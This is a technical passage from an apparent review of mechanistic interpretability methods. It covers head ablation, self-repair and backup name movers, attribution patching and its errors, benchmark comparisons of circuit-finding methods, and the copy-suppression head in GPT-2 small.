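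*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* identifies where an additive model fails even for logits. Removing a head changes the input to the MLP in the same layer, so the MLP's output changes too. Across 39 removals in small trained transformers, the additive model predicted the result less accurately when this interaction was larger (rank correlation −0.83). The first 14 removals suggested a sharp threshold below which the additive model works, but the other 25 did not show it.

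### Four heads that retrieve a code word

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, measured a case like this in a 51-million-parameter model with 128 heads. The training text mixed simple stories with a memory task, in which a sentence gives a secret code word and a later question asks for it. Xu picked four heads in the first layer because their outputs became much more varied while the model was learning the task. When the model has to answer, each of these heads puts 14% to 27% of its attention on the code word, while no other head in that layer puts more than about 6% there.

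Xu then replaced the heads' outputs with zero, singly and together.

| Heads removed from the first layer | Accuracy | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four control heads | 0.847 | −0.004 |

The losses from removing the heads one at a time add up to 0.366, about half the loss from removing them together. Someone who tested heads one at a time would probably keep head 15 and discard head 3, because removing head 3 did no more damage than removing a random set of heads from the same layer. The joint loss was also large earlier in training (0.586) and later (0.822).

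These four heads can't be compensating for each other, because heads in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. Either the later layers can work with the remaining heads' outputs, or the accuracy measure is too coarse to show smaller losses. Measuring logit differences for the same removals would help distinguish these explanations.

The joint result also doesn't show that head 3 matters. Removing only the other three heads might lower accuracy just as much, and Xu didn't test that. It is also unclear whether the four heads specialise in this task, as Xu concludes. Removing them raised the loss on ordinary text from 1.706 to 1.823, but removing the control heads raised it to 1.802. The table comes from a single training run, and in other runs Xu found that different heads did the task.

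### Measuring self-repair

When later components do react, the result can be self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the removal and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

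*The Hydra Effect* had already found that when researchers remove one attention layer, another can compensate. Each removal affected only a few later layers. The models were trained without dropout, which rules out an obvious explanation for the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which teaches the network to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads from several families of models running on ordinary text. They found partial self-repair for many heads in the later layers, on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single mechanism or simple rule was unlikely to explain self-repair,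 and identified two partial causes.

One is the final normalisation. If $\sigma$ is the normalisation scale before the removal and $\sigma'$ the scale after it, and no later component changes its output, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the scale so that $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the head's direct effect. Removals usually shrink the scale because a head with a large direct effect tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Across many layers, this rescaling offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda consider the figure only a rough indication.

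The other cause is erasure, in which a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and self-repair is 0.7. Much of the erasure came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer. For one head of Llama-7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 offset at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases, but the neuron differed between prompts, and many others changed slightly in both directions. Attention heads can also erase, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after removing the name movers to two heads that normally lower the logits of names.

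Rushing and Nanda also speculate that models have backups because several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it leaves a signal that it is done. In support of this, the backup name movers copy names on other kinds of text even when nothing has been removed. However, previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to have backups.

### Finding the backups of a known circuit

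Backup heads can hide much of the effect of removing the name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured a logit difference of 2.57 in GPT-2 small, using 96 sentences from a single template. Removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backup name movers that Wang and colleagues had identified rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the eleven single removals combined.

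To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate twice, once from the full model and once from a model that already lacks a known set of components $S$. A candidate $u$ scores

$$\text{score}_S(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup \{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

Here $z_0$ is the full model's logits, and the other subscripts list what was removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, using the same probability-weighted variance as the effectiveness score for single weights. A component that matters equally with and without $S$ scores zero, and a backup scores above zero.

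They also prove that the second removal can be unavoidable. Suppose the logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1 - q)\,a_b\,\big]\, w$$

where $q$ is 1 when $S$ is present and 0 when it isn't, $a_b$ is the backup's activation, and $w$ is a fixed change in the logits. Both the backup and an irrelevant component have an activation of 1, but the irrelevant one doesn't appear in the formula.

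With $S$ present, the bracket is 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so removing the backup changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero, just as for the irrelevant component. If $S$ is removed first, the bracket equals $a_b$, and removing the backup then removes $w$. This is the OR case again. A score that uses only a component's activation, gradient and single-removal effect in the full model cannot distinguish the backup from the irrelevant component.

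Gong and colleagues tested the method by ranking the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small and checking how high the eight known backups ranked. They scored the ranking by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| How the heads are ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the full model | 0.603 |
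| Best gradient-based score in the full model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with a wrong set removed first | 0.40 |
| Correlation with the name movers' output size in the full model | 0.93 |

As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets didn't reveal the backups, so the high score depends on removing the right heads and not just on disturbing the model. Normalisation doesn't explain the high score either, because fixing its scales at their original values raised the score to 0.983.

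The last row of the table weakens the case that a second removal is needed in practice. In the full model, the heads whose outputs grow and shrink together with those of the name movers are mostly the backups. The proof doesn't cover this score, because the score compares components with each other. The proof also doesn't cover reading the weights.

The rankings are also less precise than 0.941 suggests, since only four of the top eight heads were known backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and those eight heads, the logit difference was 0.99 away from its value after removing the name movers and the known backups. Removing random heads instead of the eight came almost as close, at 1.24, though the method's choices matched the full output distribution much better.

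Some evidence suggests that the method works beyond this task. In GPT-2 small, the score correlated positively with measured self-repair in eleven of twelve tests across four mechanisms, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the method chose heads to add to a circuit of induction heads. The chosen heads did better than random heads in all eight, but better than the next-strongest induction heads in only five.

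### Was the opposition already there?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that self-repair does have a single mechanism. According to the paper, later components already respond to the signal in the normal run, usually by opposing it, and removing the signal only stops this opposition. This mechanism resembles erasure, but the paper claims it also explains the backup heads.

Most of the evidence comes from four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true. Each true statement has a false partner that differs in one detail. The measure is the average logit of the right answer's tokens minus the average logit of the wrong answer's tokens. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons with those from the partner statement reduced this measure by 53% to 57%.

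The paper puts every possible replacement for such a neuron on one scale. If the neuron's activation is $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a' - a$$

The dose is +1 in a normal run and −1 when the neuron has its partner's activation. A dose of 0 is the midpoint between these two activations, where the neuron doesn't distinguish true from false.

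Suppose the activation is 5 on a statement and 1 on its partner. Replacing it with zero gives a dose of −1.5, which is beyond the value for the opposite answer. If another pair has activations of 3.2 and 2.8, replacing the activation with zero gives a dose of −15. The same replacement value can therefore be a moderate intervention on one prompt and an extreme one on another, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda observed.

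The researchers set the neurons to several doses and measured the contribution of 81 later directions, which were neurons, attention channels and singular vectors. To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement and recorded how far the measure fell. They describe the result with a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

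Here $\text{own}_r$ is what direction $r$ contributes at a dose of 0, and $\gamma_r$ is how much its contribution depends on the dose. The paper calls a direction with negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight and one with positive $\gamma_r$ a relay.

One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has $\text{own}_r = -1.79$ and $\gamma_r = -1.16$. According to the line, it lowers the measure by 2.95 in a normal run, by 1.79 at a dose of 0 and by 0.63 at a dose of −1. Someone who compared only the normal run with the run at a dose of 0 would see the neuron's contribution rise by 1.16 and might call it a backup, although it opposes the right answer in all three cases.

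### How well the straight line fits

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This shows that those directions respond to the dose, but not that they respond linearly.

The researchers also tested the lines at doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which they had left out of the fit. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance there, depending on the model. The paper reports that adding a quadratic term cut the error to about one sixth of the line's but barely changed the slopes. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses usually level off and the line no longer fits.

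The researchers chose the 81 directions because their output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". The ratio of counterweights to relays may therefore differ among other components.

The slopes are also related to the weights. For each later direction, the researchers compared the vector that the main neuron writes with the weights through which the direction reads the stream. Directions with a better match, relative to 2,000 random readers in the same layer, tended to have steeper slopes, with a rank correlation of 0.73 over all four models. The match can't predict whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, because it ignores the sign, and it covers only the direct path from the neuron to the direction. It correlated about as strongly with a direction's contribution in the normal run as with its slope, so it may only identify directions that matter to the verdict.

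The paper's other test uses the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. The researchers varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten later heads from the published circuit. Seven had a reliable slope and a roughly straight response. All seven were counterweights, and five of them are backup name movers. Head 10.7, one of the two copy-suppression heads, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

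The other copy-suppression head, 11.10, at first seemed an exception because its response was curved. When the researchers also set head 10.7 to each dose, the response became nearly straight and its slope almost four times as steep, because head 10.7 had been absorbing most of it.

### What would settle the question

A negative slope alone doesn't show that a component opposed the behaviour before the removal. If $q$ in the proof's formula falls gradually from 1 to 0 instead of switching, the backup contributes $(1 - q)w$. This is a straight line with a negative slope, yet the backup contributes nothing in the normal run, where $q = 1$. It therefore counts as both a dormant backup and a counterweight.

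The contribution in the normal run, at a dose of +1, would distinguish these cases. It is clearly negative for the Qwen neuron, so "released opposition" describes that case accurately. But Gong and colleagues found that the eight backup name movers together contributed +0.57 directly to the correct name before any removal, and that this contribution increased afterward. The two studies measured contributions differently, so the best test would be to measure each backup's total effect at +1.

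Examining the response on single prompts would also help. A backup that switches on below some level of the signal should not respond until the signal falls to that level, and should then respond abruptly, whereas a constant coupling should respond to even a small reduction. The published lines are fitted to averages over hundreds of prompts. If the backup switches on at a different level on each prompt, averaging can smooth the abrupt responses into what looks like a straight line.

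A third test is to repeat Rushing and Nanda's experiment on ordinary text and calculate the dose that each replacement delivered. If self-repair has a single mechanism, the dose and a fixed slope for each later component should explain most of the variation in self-repair between tokens. Prompts from ordinary text have no natural partners, so the experimenter would first have to define the contrast. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* covers only tasks with matched pairs and a one-token answer, and its claim of a single mechanism remains unproven outside them.

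A smaller disagreement is about normalisation. The paper attributes at most 4.5% of the changes it checked to rescaling, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda reported. But it checked only three neurons, and it swapped activations, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed whole heads. Swapping activations doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, so both figures can be right.

### Removing sets and freezing later components

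Whichever explanation is correct, a small effect from removing one component isn't enough to rule it out. Rushing and Nanda think self-repair seldom changes which components are found to belong in a circuit, because a few components matter far more than the rest and the repair is usually partial. The risk of wrongly excluding a component is greatest for those near the cut-off, and on narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete, as with the name movers.

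When several components seem to do the same job, the simplest precaution is to remove them together. The effect should be compared with that of removing other sets of the same size from the same layers, as in Xu's experiment. If the set matters, one can leave each member out of it in turn to check whether that member is needed. Testing every possible set isn't practical, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three.

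One can avoid most of this work by removing all the components already known to be important and comparing every other component's effect with them intact and with them removed. For three known heads and 141 candidates, this takes 283 runs in addition to the normal run. The whole test took under six seconds on one graphics processor with 48 prompts. The change in a candidate's effect when the three heads are removed combines its interactions with each head, with each pair and with all three together. Backups may have backups of their own, so one can add any that are found to the removed set and repeat the test.

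Freezing later components at their original values shows who is doing the repairing. If $M$ is the logit difference, the repair that component $u$ carries after the removal of $S$ is

$$\text{repair}(u) = M(S \text{ removed}) - M(S \text{ removed}, u \text{ frozen})$$

After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups together, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. It fell by 0.90 when they froze the eight heads their method ranked highest, and by 0.27 on average, with a large spread, when they froze eight random heads. When there are several backups, freezing them as a group is safer, because the others may compensate if only one is frozen.

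Freezing everything after the removed component isolates its direct effect. If the aim is to remove an ability from the model, the later components have to be able to respond to the removal, as they will when someone uses the edited model.

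## Scanning thousands of components at low cost

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so removing them one at a time on 100 prompts takes 14,400 single-prompt runs. The same scan takes about 3.7 million runs for the model's 36,864 MLP neurons and about a million for its 10,296 pairs of heads. Testing every subset of heads is impossible because there are $2^{144}$ subsets, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$.

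Most of these scans are still manageable in a model this small. The search for backup name movers took under six seconds for about 13,600 single-prompt runs. At that speed, scanning the heads takes a few seconds and scanning the neurons takes under half an hour.

The compute needed to ablate every component rises steeply with larger models and longer prompts, especially if each neuron at each token counts as a separate component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, put the number of such components at 2.7 billion for one 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. At that size, researchers have to estimate most effects and run real ablations on only a short list of components.

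### Attribution patching

The most common estimate is attribution patching. It approximates what would happen if a component's output changed to its value on a contrasting prompt. Actually making that change is called activation patching, and takes one run per component. Attribution patching instead uses the gradient, which shows how fast the measure of behaviour changes with each number inside the model. For the sentence about Mary and John, the steps are:

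1. Run the original sentence and record every component's output.
2. Run a contrasting sentence, for example one in which Mary gives the drink, and record every component's output again.
3. Run a backward pass from the logit difference on the original sentence. This gives the gradient for every component's output at once.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between its two outputs by the gradient, coordinate by coordinate, and add up the products.

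If $z$ is the component's output on the original sentence and $\tilde{z}$ its output on the contrasting one, the estimate is

$$M(x) - M(x \mid do(z = \tilde{z})) \approx (z - \tilde{z}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}$$

For zero or mean ablation, $\tilde{z}$ is zero or the mean, and the rest is the same.

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component on one pair of prompts. A backward pass takes about as long as two forward passes, so the total time is about that of four forward passes. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calculated the speedup for GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, so the estimate is about 30,000 times faster.

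The estimates also add up within a layer. The score of an attention block is the sum of its heads' scores, and a head's score is the sum of its scores at each position. Scores from different layers don't add up this way, because an early head's score already includes its influence through later heads.

### When the gradient misleads

Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, and $a$ is the attention score of "Mary" minus that of "John". The attention weight on "Mary" is then

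$$M(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a}}$$

The weight is 0.998 on the original sentence, where $a$ is 6, and 0.119 on the contrasting sentence, where $a$ is −2, so the replacement actually changes the weight by 0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, and multiplying that by the change of 8 in $a$ gives an estimate of only 0.02. This flatness is called saturation, and it makes an important component look irrelevant.

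The estimate can also be too large. If $a$ starts at 0, where the curve is steepest, and the replacement is −8, the estimate is 2. The true effect is 0.5, and a weight between 0 and 1 can't change by more than 1. An overestimate does little harm because a real ablation will reveal it, but an underestimate is worse because nobody will think to test the component.

Integrated gradients reduce both errors by averaging the gradient at $m$ points between the two values:

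$$(z - \tilde{z}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M}{\partial z}\bigg|_{z_k}$$

In the first example, the gradients at 5, 3, 1 and −1 are 0.007, 0.045, 0.197 and 0.197. Their average is 0.111, which gives an estimate of 0.89, close to the true 0.88.

Moving each component's output along its own path requires a separate set of passes for each component. A faster version moves the input embeddings in steps from those of the contrasting prompt to those of the original, and records every component's gradient at each step. All components can then share the same five steps, but the result is still an approximation, even with more steps, because the rest of the model changes along with each component.

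Kramár and colleagues proposed a more targeted correction for attention. They compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues also found that cancellation can cause underestimates. Suppose a neuron raises the measure by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the reduction by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. This helps most on single prompts. The same cancellation rarely recurs on other prompts, so averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem.

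### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching's estimates with the results of real patching in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task.

They also tested a second-order correction, which accounts for how the gradient changes. It can be applied once or in several smaller steps.

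| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | Not run |

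Zhang and Wang didn't run integrated gradients on the larger models because following each head's own path would have taken about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. The corrections work well on some tasks, but factual recall remains hard to estimate, and a single correction can make estimates worse. It also wouldn't fix the estimate for the saturated attention weight in the example above, raising it only from 0.02 to 0.10.

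The correction is more useful as a warning. If it is large compared with the original estimate, that estimate is unreliable. In the saturated example, the ratio of the correction to the estimate is 4, well above Zhang and Wang's suggested threshold of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large.

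Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, part of the published circuit for the Mary and John task, has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The warning score flagged it, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

According to Nanda, the approximation is decent for small outputs, such as those of attention heads, but poor for the whole residual stream. Whole layers are few enough to ablate directly instead.

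### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

One can also estimate effects without gradients. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, remove 5% or 10% of the components at random, record the output, and repeat this many times. They then fit a linear model by least squares:

$$M(\text{without } C) \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C} w_i$$

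Here $C$ is the set of removed components, $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of component $i$, and $b$ is a constant. The method is called COAR.

COAR was tested on image classifiers by predicting the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit after new random removals of components. The last three columns give the average correlation between predicted and actual results for COAR and for two simpler methods that add up single-component effects.

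| Model | Components | Removals used for the fit | COAR | Removing one at a time | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 matrix rows | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

COAR takes between 2 and 22 runs per component, so it is slower than removing components one at a time, but it measures each component while others are missing. For example, removing two heads joined by OR one at a time shows no effect for either. If each head is missing from a random 10% of runs, the linear fit gives each an effect of 0.1, because a head matters only in the runs that lack the other one. Random variation could hide an effect this small.

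The new removals were the same size as those used for the fit, which favours COAR. When Shah and colleagues removed 10% of ResNet-50 instead of 5%, the correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.48.

### How the methods rank on a benchmark

A good estimate of single effects doesn't guarantee a good circuit, since a circuit test removes many connections at once. *MIB* therefore ranks methods by the circuits they produce. Each method scores every connection, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to the full model, replacing the rest with values from a contrasting prompt. It then calculates

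$$f = \frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\text{nothing kept})}{M(\text{full model}) - M(\text{nothing kept})}$$

An $f$ of 1 means the circuit favors the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. The table shows the average distance of $f$ from 1 over all circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 small, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Mary and John | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
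|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | Not run | Not run |
| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients along the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients along activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.69 |

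Patching each connection measures its effect exactly, but in Qwen it produced much worse circuits than the estimates did. *MIB* suggests this is because patching is so slow that it was run on fewer prompts, and because the exact effects of single connections still don't predict what happens when many are removed at once. Circuits built from whole components do badly because keeping a component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections.

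Integrated gradients along the input did best on average across the benchmark, but no method was consistently best. Plain attribution patching did better on the science questions.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes an open competition on the same benchmark. One team discarded connections whose scores changed sign when it resampled the prompts, and also changed how it selected the rest. This reduced the distance for Qwen on Mary and John from 0.02 to 0.01, but for Llama on multiple choice the distance was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for integrated gradients along the input. Another team averaged the scores of four methods. This mostly improved a second benchmark score, the area under $f$, which rose from 1.85 to 2.43 for GPT-2.

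### Learning the ranking

*Matryoshka attribution* leads the official leaderboard for that second score, with an average of 5.6 compared with 1.95 for the next entry. It learns a ranking by training on the circuit test itself. At each step it picks a random number $k$ and gives each component a weight

$$\alpha_i = \text{sigmoid}(s_i + c_k)$$

where $s_i$ is the component's score and $c_k$ is a constant that makes the weights add up to $k$. A weight of 1 leaves the component alone, a weight of 0 gives it its value from the contrasting prompt, and other weights mix the two. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to improve the output. Because $k$ keeps changing, one set of scores has to work for circuits of every size. Earlier methods that learn which components to keep needed a separate training run for each size, at about 50 times the total cost.

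However, an average leaderboard score of 5.6 means, as with the 150% score for the Mary and John circuit, that the circuits leave out the components that normally oppose the correct answer. Methods therefore score well by finding the components that support an answer, not by matching the full model. The paper itself criticises the score because $f$ has no upper limit and because large circuits account for most of the area. A random ranking earns about 0.25 because $f$ has to reach 1 when the circuit includes the whole model.

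The paper therefore adds a measure of how often small circuits favor the correct answer, giving equal weight to each tenfold increase in circuit size. On this measure, the standard version of the method either beat integrated gradients or came close, depending on the type of component, so the lead of integrated gradients is much smaller than on the leaderboard.

The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads much as *Matryoshka attribution* did, but ranked MLP blocks very differently. Gradient scores for MLP blocks are therefore worth checking by ablation, which is practical in GPT-2 small because it has only twelve such blocks.

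Gradient scans also work for individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. They also traced questions that require going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons handled particular steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer. They conclude that circuits made of neurons are as sparse as those made of sparse-autoencoder features, which would avoid the need to train an autoencoder.

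### How much the circuits change between scans

A scan can give different results on a second set of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, ICML 2026) measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: Mary and John, subject–verb agreement, and completing a year so that it is later than a given one.

Some of the variation between prompts reflects real differences in a connection's effect. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect across prompts was typically about half its average. For attribution patching estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

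They then repeated the whole search on changed data and measured how much the circuits overlapped (shared connections divided by all those in either).

| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New sets of prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuit more than using new ones did. Resampling with repeats leaves out about a third of the prompts, so each search has less distinct data. The last row also covers fewer tasks, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts.

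Changing the settings had a larger effect. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10, with an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so their error rates give almost no reason to prefer one over the other. When random noise in the input replaced the contrasting prompt, the circuit also depended on the amount of noise.

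The model's mechanisms may still be stable despite these results. Many of the circuits matched the model poorly. On Mary and John, those from the instruction-tuned Llama had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Some of the changes may also come from connections near the cut-off. If a connection's score varies between prompts by as much as its average, averaging over 100 prompts still leaves an uncertainty of 10%. That hardly affects the strongest connections, but it can easily reorder weaker ones. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap measure gives all connections equal weight and could miss a stable core.

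Seth and colleagues, by contrast, report that the same family of methods gives highly stable circuits when they resample the data. Their toolkit scores heads, MLP blocks or neurons instead of connections, which may explain part of the difference.

Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting the average overlap and how much the circuit's error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8. All the averages in the table are below that. They also recommend reporting how the circuit changes with the settings and the contrasting input.

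### Confirming the results by ablation

The safest way to use any of these estimates is to scan every component, then ablate the top scorers to catch overestimates and a random sample of the low scorers to check whether the scan missed much.

Suppose we scan the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts, then ablate the top 200 and 300 chosen at random from the rest. The scan takes about as much computation as 400 forward passes, and the ablations take 50,000 forward passes. The total is 1.4% of the computation needed to ablate every neuron.

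If none of the 300 sampled low scorers has a sizeable effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all low scorers do. That could still be more than 300 neurons, so a random sample is better at detecting a general failure of the scan than a few missed components. Kramár and colleagues address this by patching random groups of low scorers. They compare the groups that contain a given component with those that don't, which gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the scan missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it can still miss backup components unless one repeats the scan with the confirmed components removed.

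The random sample can also improve the other estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the errors of attribution patching on a single prompt tend to have the same sign for many components. They ablate a sample drawn equally from high, middle and low scorers, take the median error, and add it to every estimate they haven't checked. They use their remaining exact measurements on the top candidates. For the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computation on the top candidates alone.

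## Combining the three methods, with one attention head as the example

A scan followed by ablation gives a list of components that matter for a behaviour, but it doesn't show what they do or whether they do the same thing in other texts. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied in *Copy Suppression* (2023), shows how far all three methods together can get towards such a description. The result is old and the model is small, but the study is unusually thorough, and others have since tested the same head.

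### What head 10.7 is supposed to do

Earlier researchers had noticed the head because it seemed to make the model's predictions worse. In the sentence about Mary and John, it lowers the logit of "Mary", the correct answer, so someone who studied only that task might think the head was a defect.

According to McDougall and colleagues, the head's main job on ordinary text is what they call copy suppression. Given the prompt "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" as the next word because it already appears in the text. At the position of "and", head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, so "war" becomes the top prediction. McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in a blog post about the study, *All's Fair in Love and Love*, that without the head the model completes the phrase as "All's fair in love and love".

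The same account applies to the sentence about Mary and John. The name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text, so the head suppresses it, though not by enough to change the answer.

### Reading the claim from the weights

The claim leads to one prediction about the OV circuit and another about the QK circuit. The OV prediction is that attending to a token should lower that token's own logit more than almost any other. McDougall and colleagues tested this using the output of the first MLP in place of the raw embeddings, and found that for 84.70% of GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten the head suppresses most. A random token would be among those ten about 0.02% of the time. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Seeing one of these in a text hardly makes it more likely to come next, so copying it would do little to improve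 the model's predictions in the first place.

The QK circuit should make the head attend to a token that the model is about to predict, so the query has to represent a prediction. McDougall and colleagues used a token's unembedding vector as the query, because a residual stream that points in that direction gives the token a high logit. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the key that best matched this query was the same token's key.

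A head that looks for earlier copies of the current word might also pass this test, because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The vector for "the next token is love" is therefore also the raw vector for "the current token is love". To rule out this explanation, the researchers repeated the test with queries made from the first MLP's output, which is how later layers mostly recognise the current token. The match became much worse, so the head responds specifically to predictions. Heads that do look for copies of the current word showed the opposite pattern.

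Both readings assume that the head attends to a single position, which holds information about only one token. To test the OV result on real text, McDougall and colleagues ran the model on an open copy of GPT-2's training data and collected the cases where the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention. In 78.24% of them, the attended token was among the ten that the head's direct contribution suppressed most, which is close to the figure from the weights.

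The check also corrected the description by showing that the head suppresses a small family of words at once. In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

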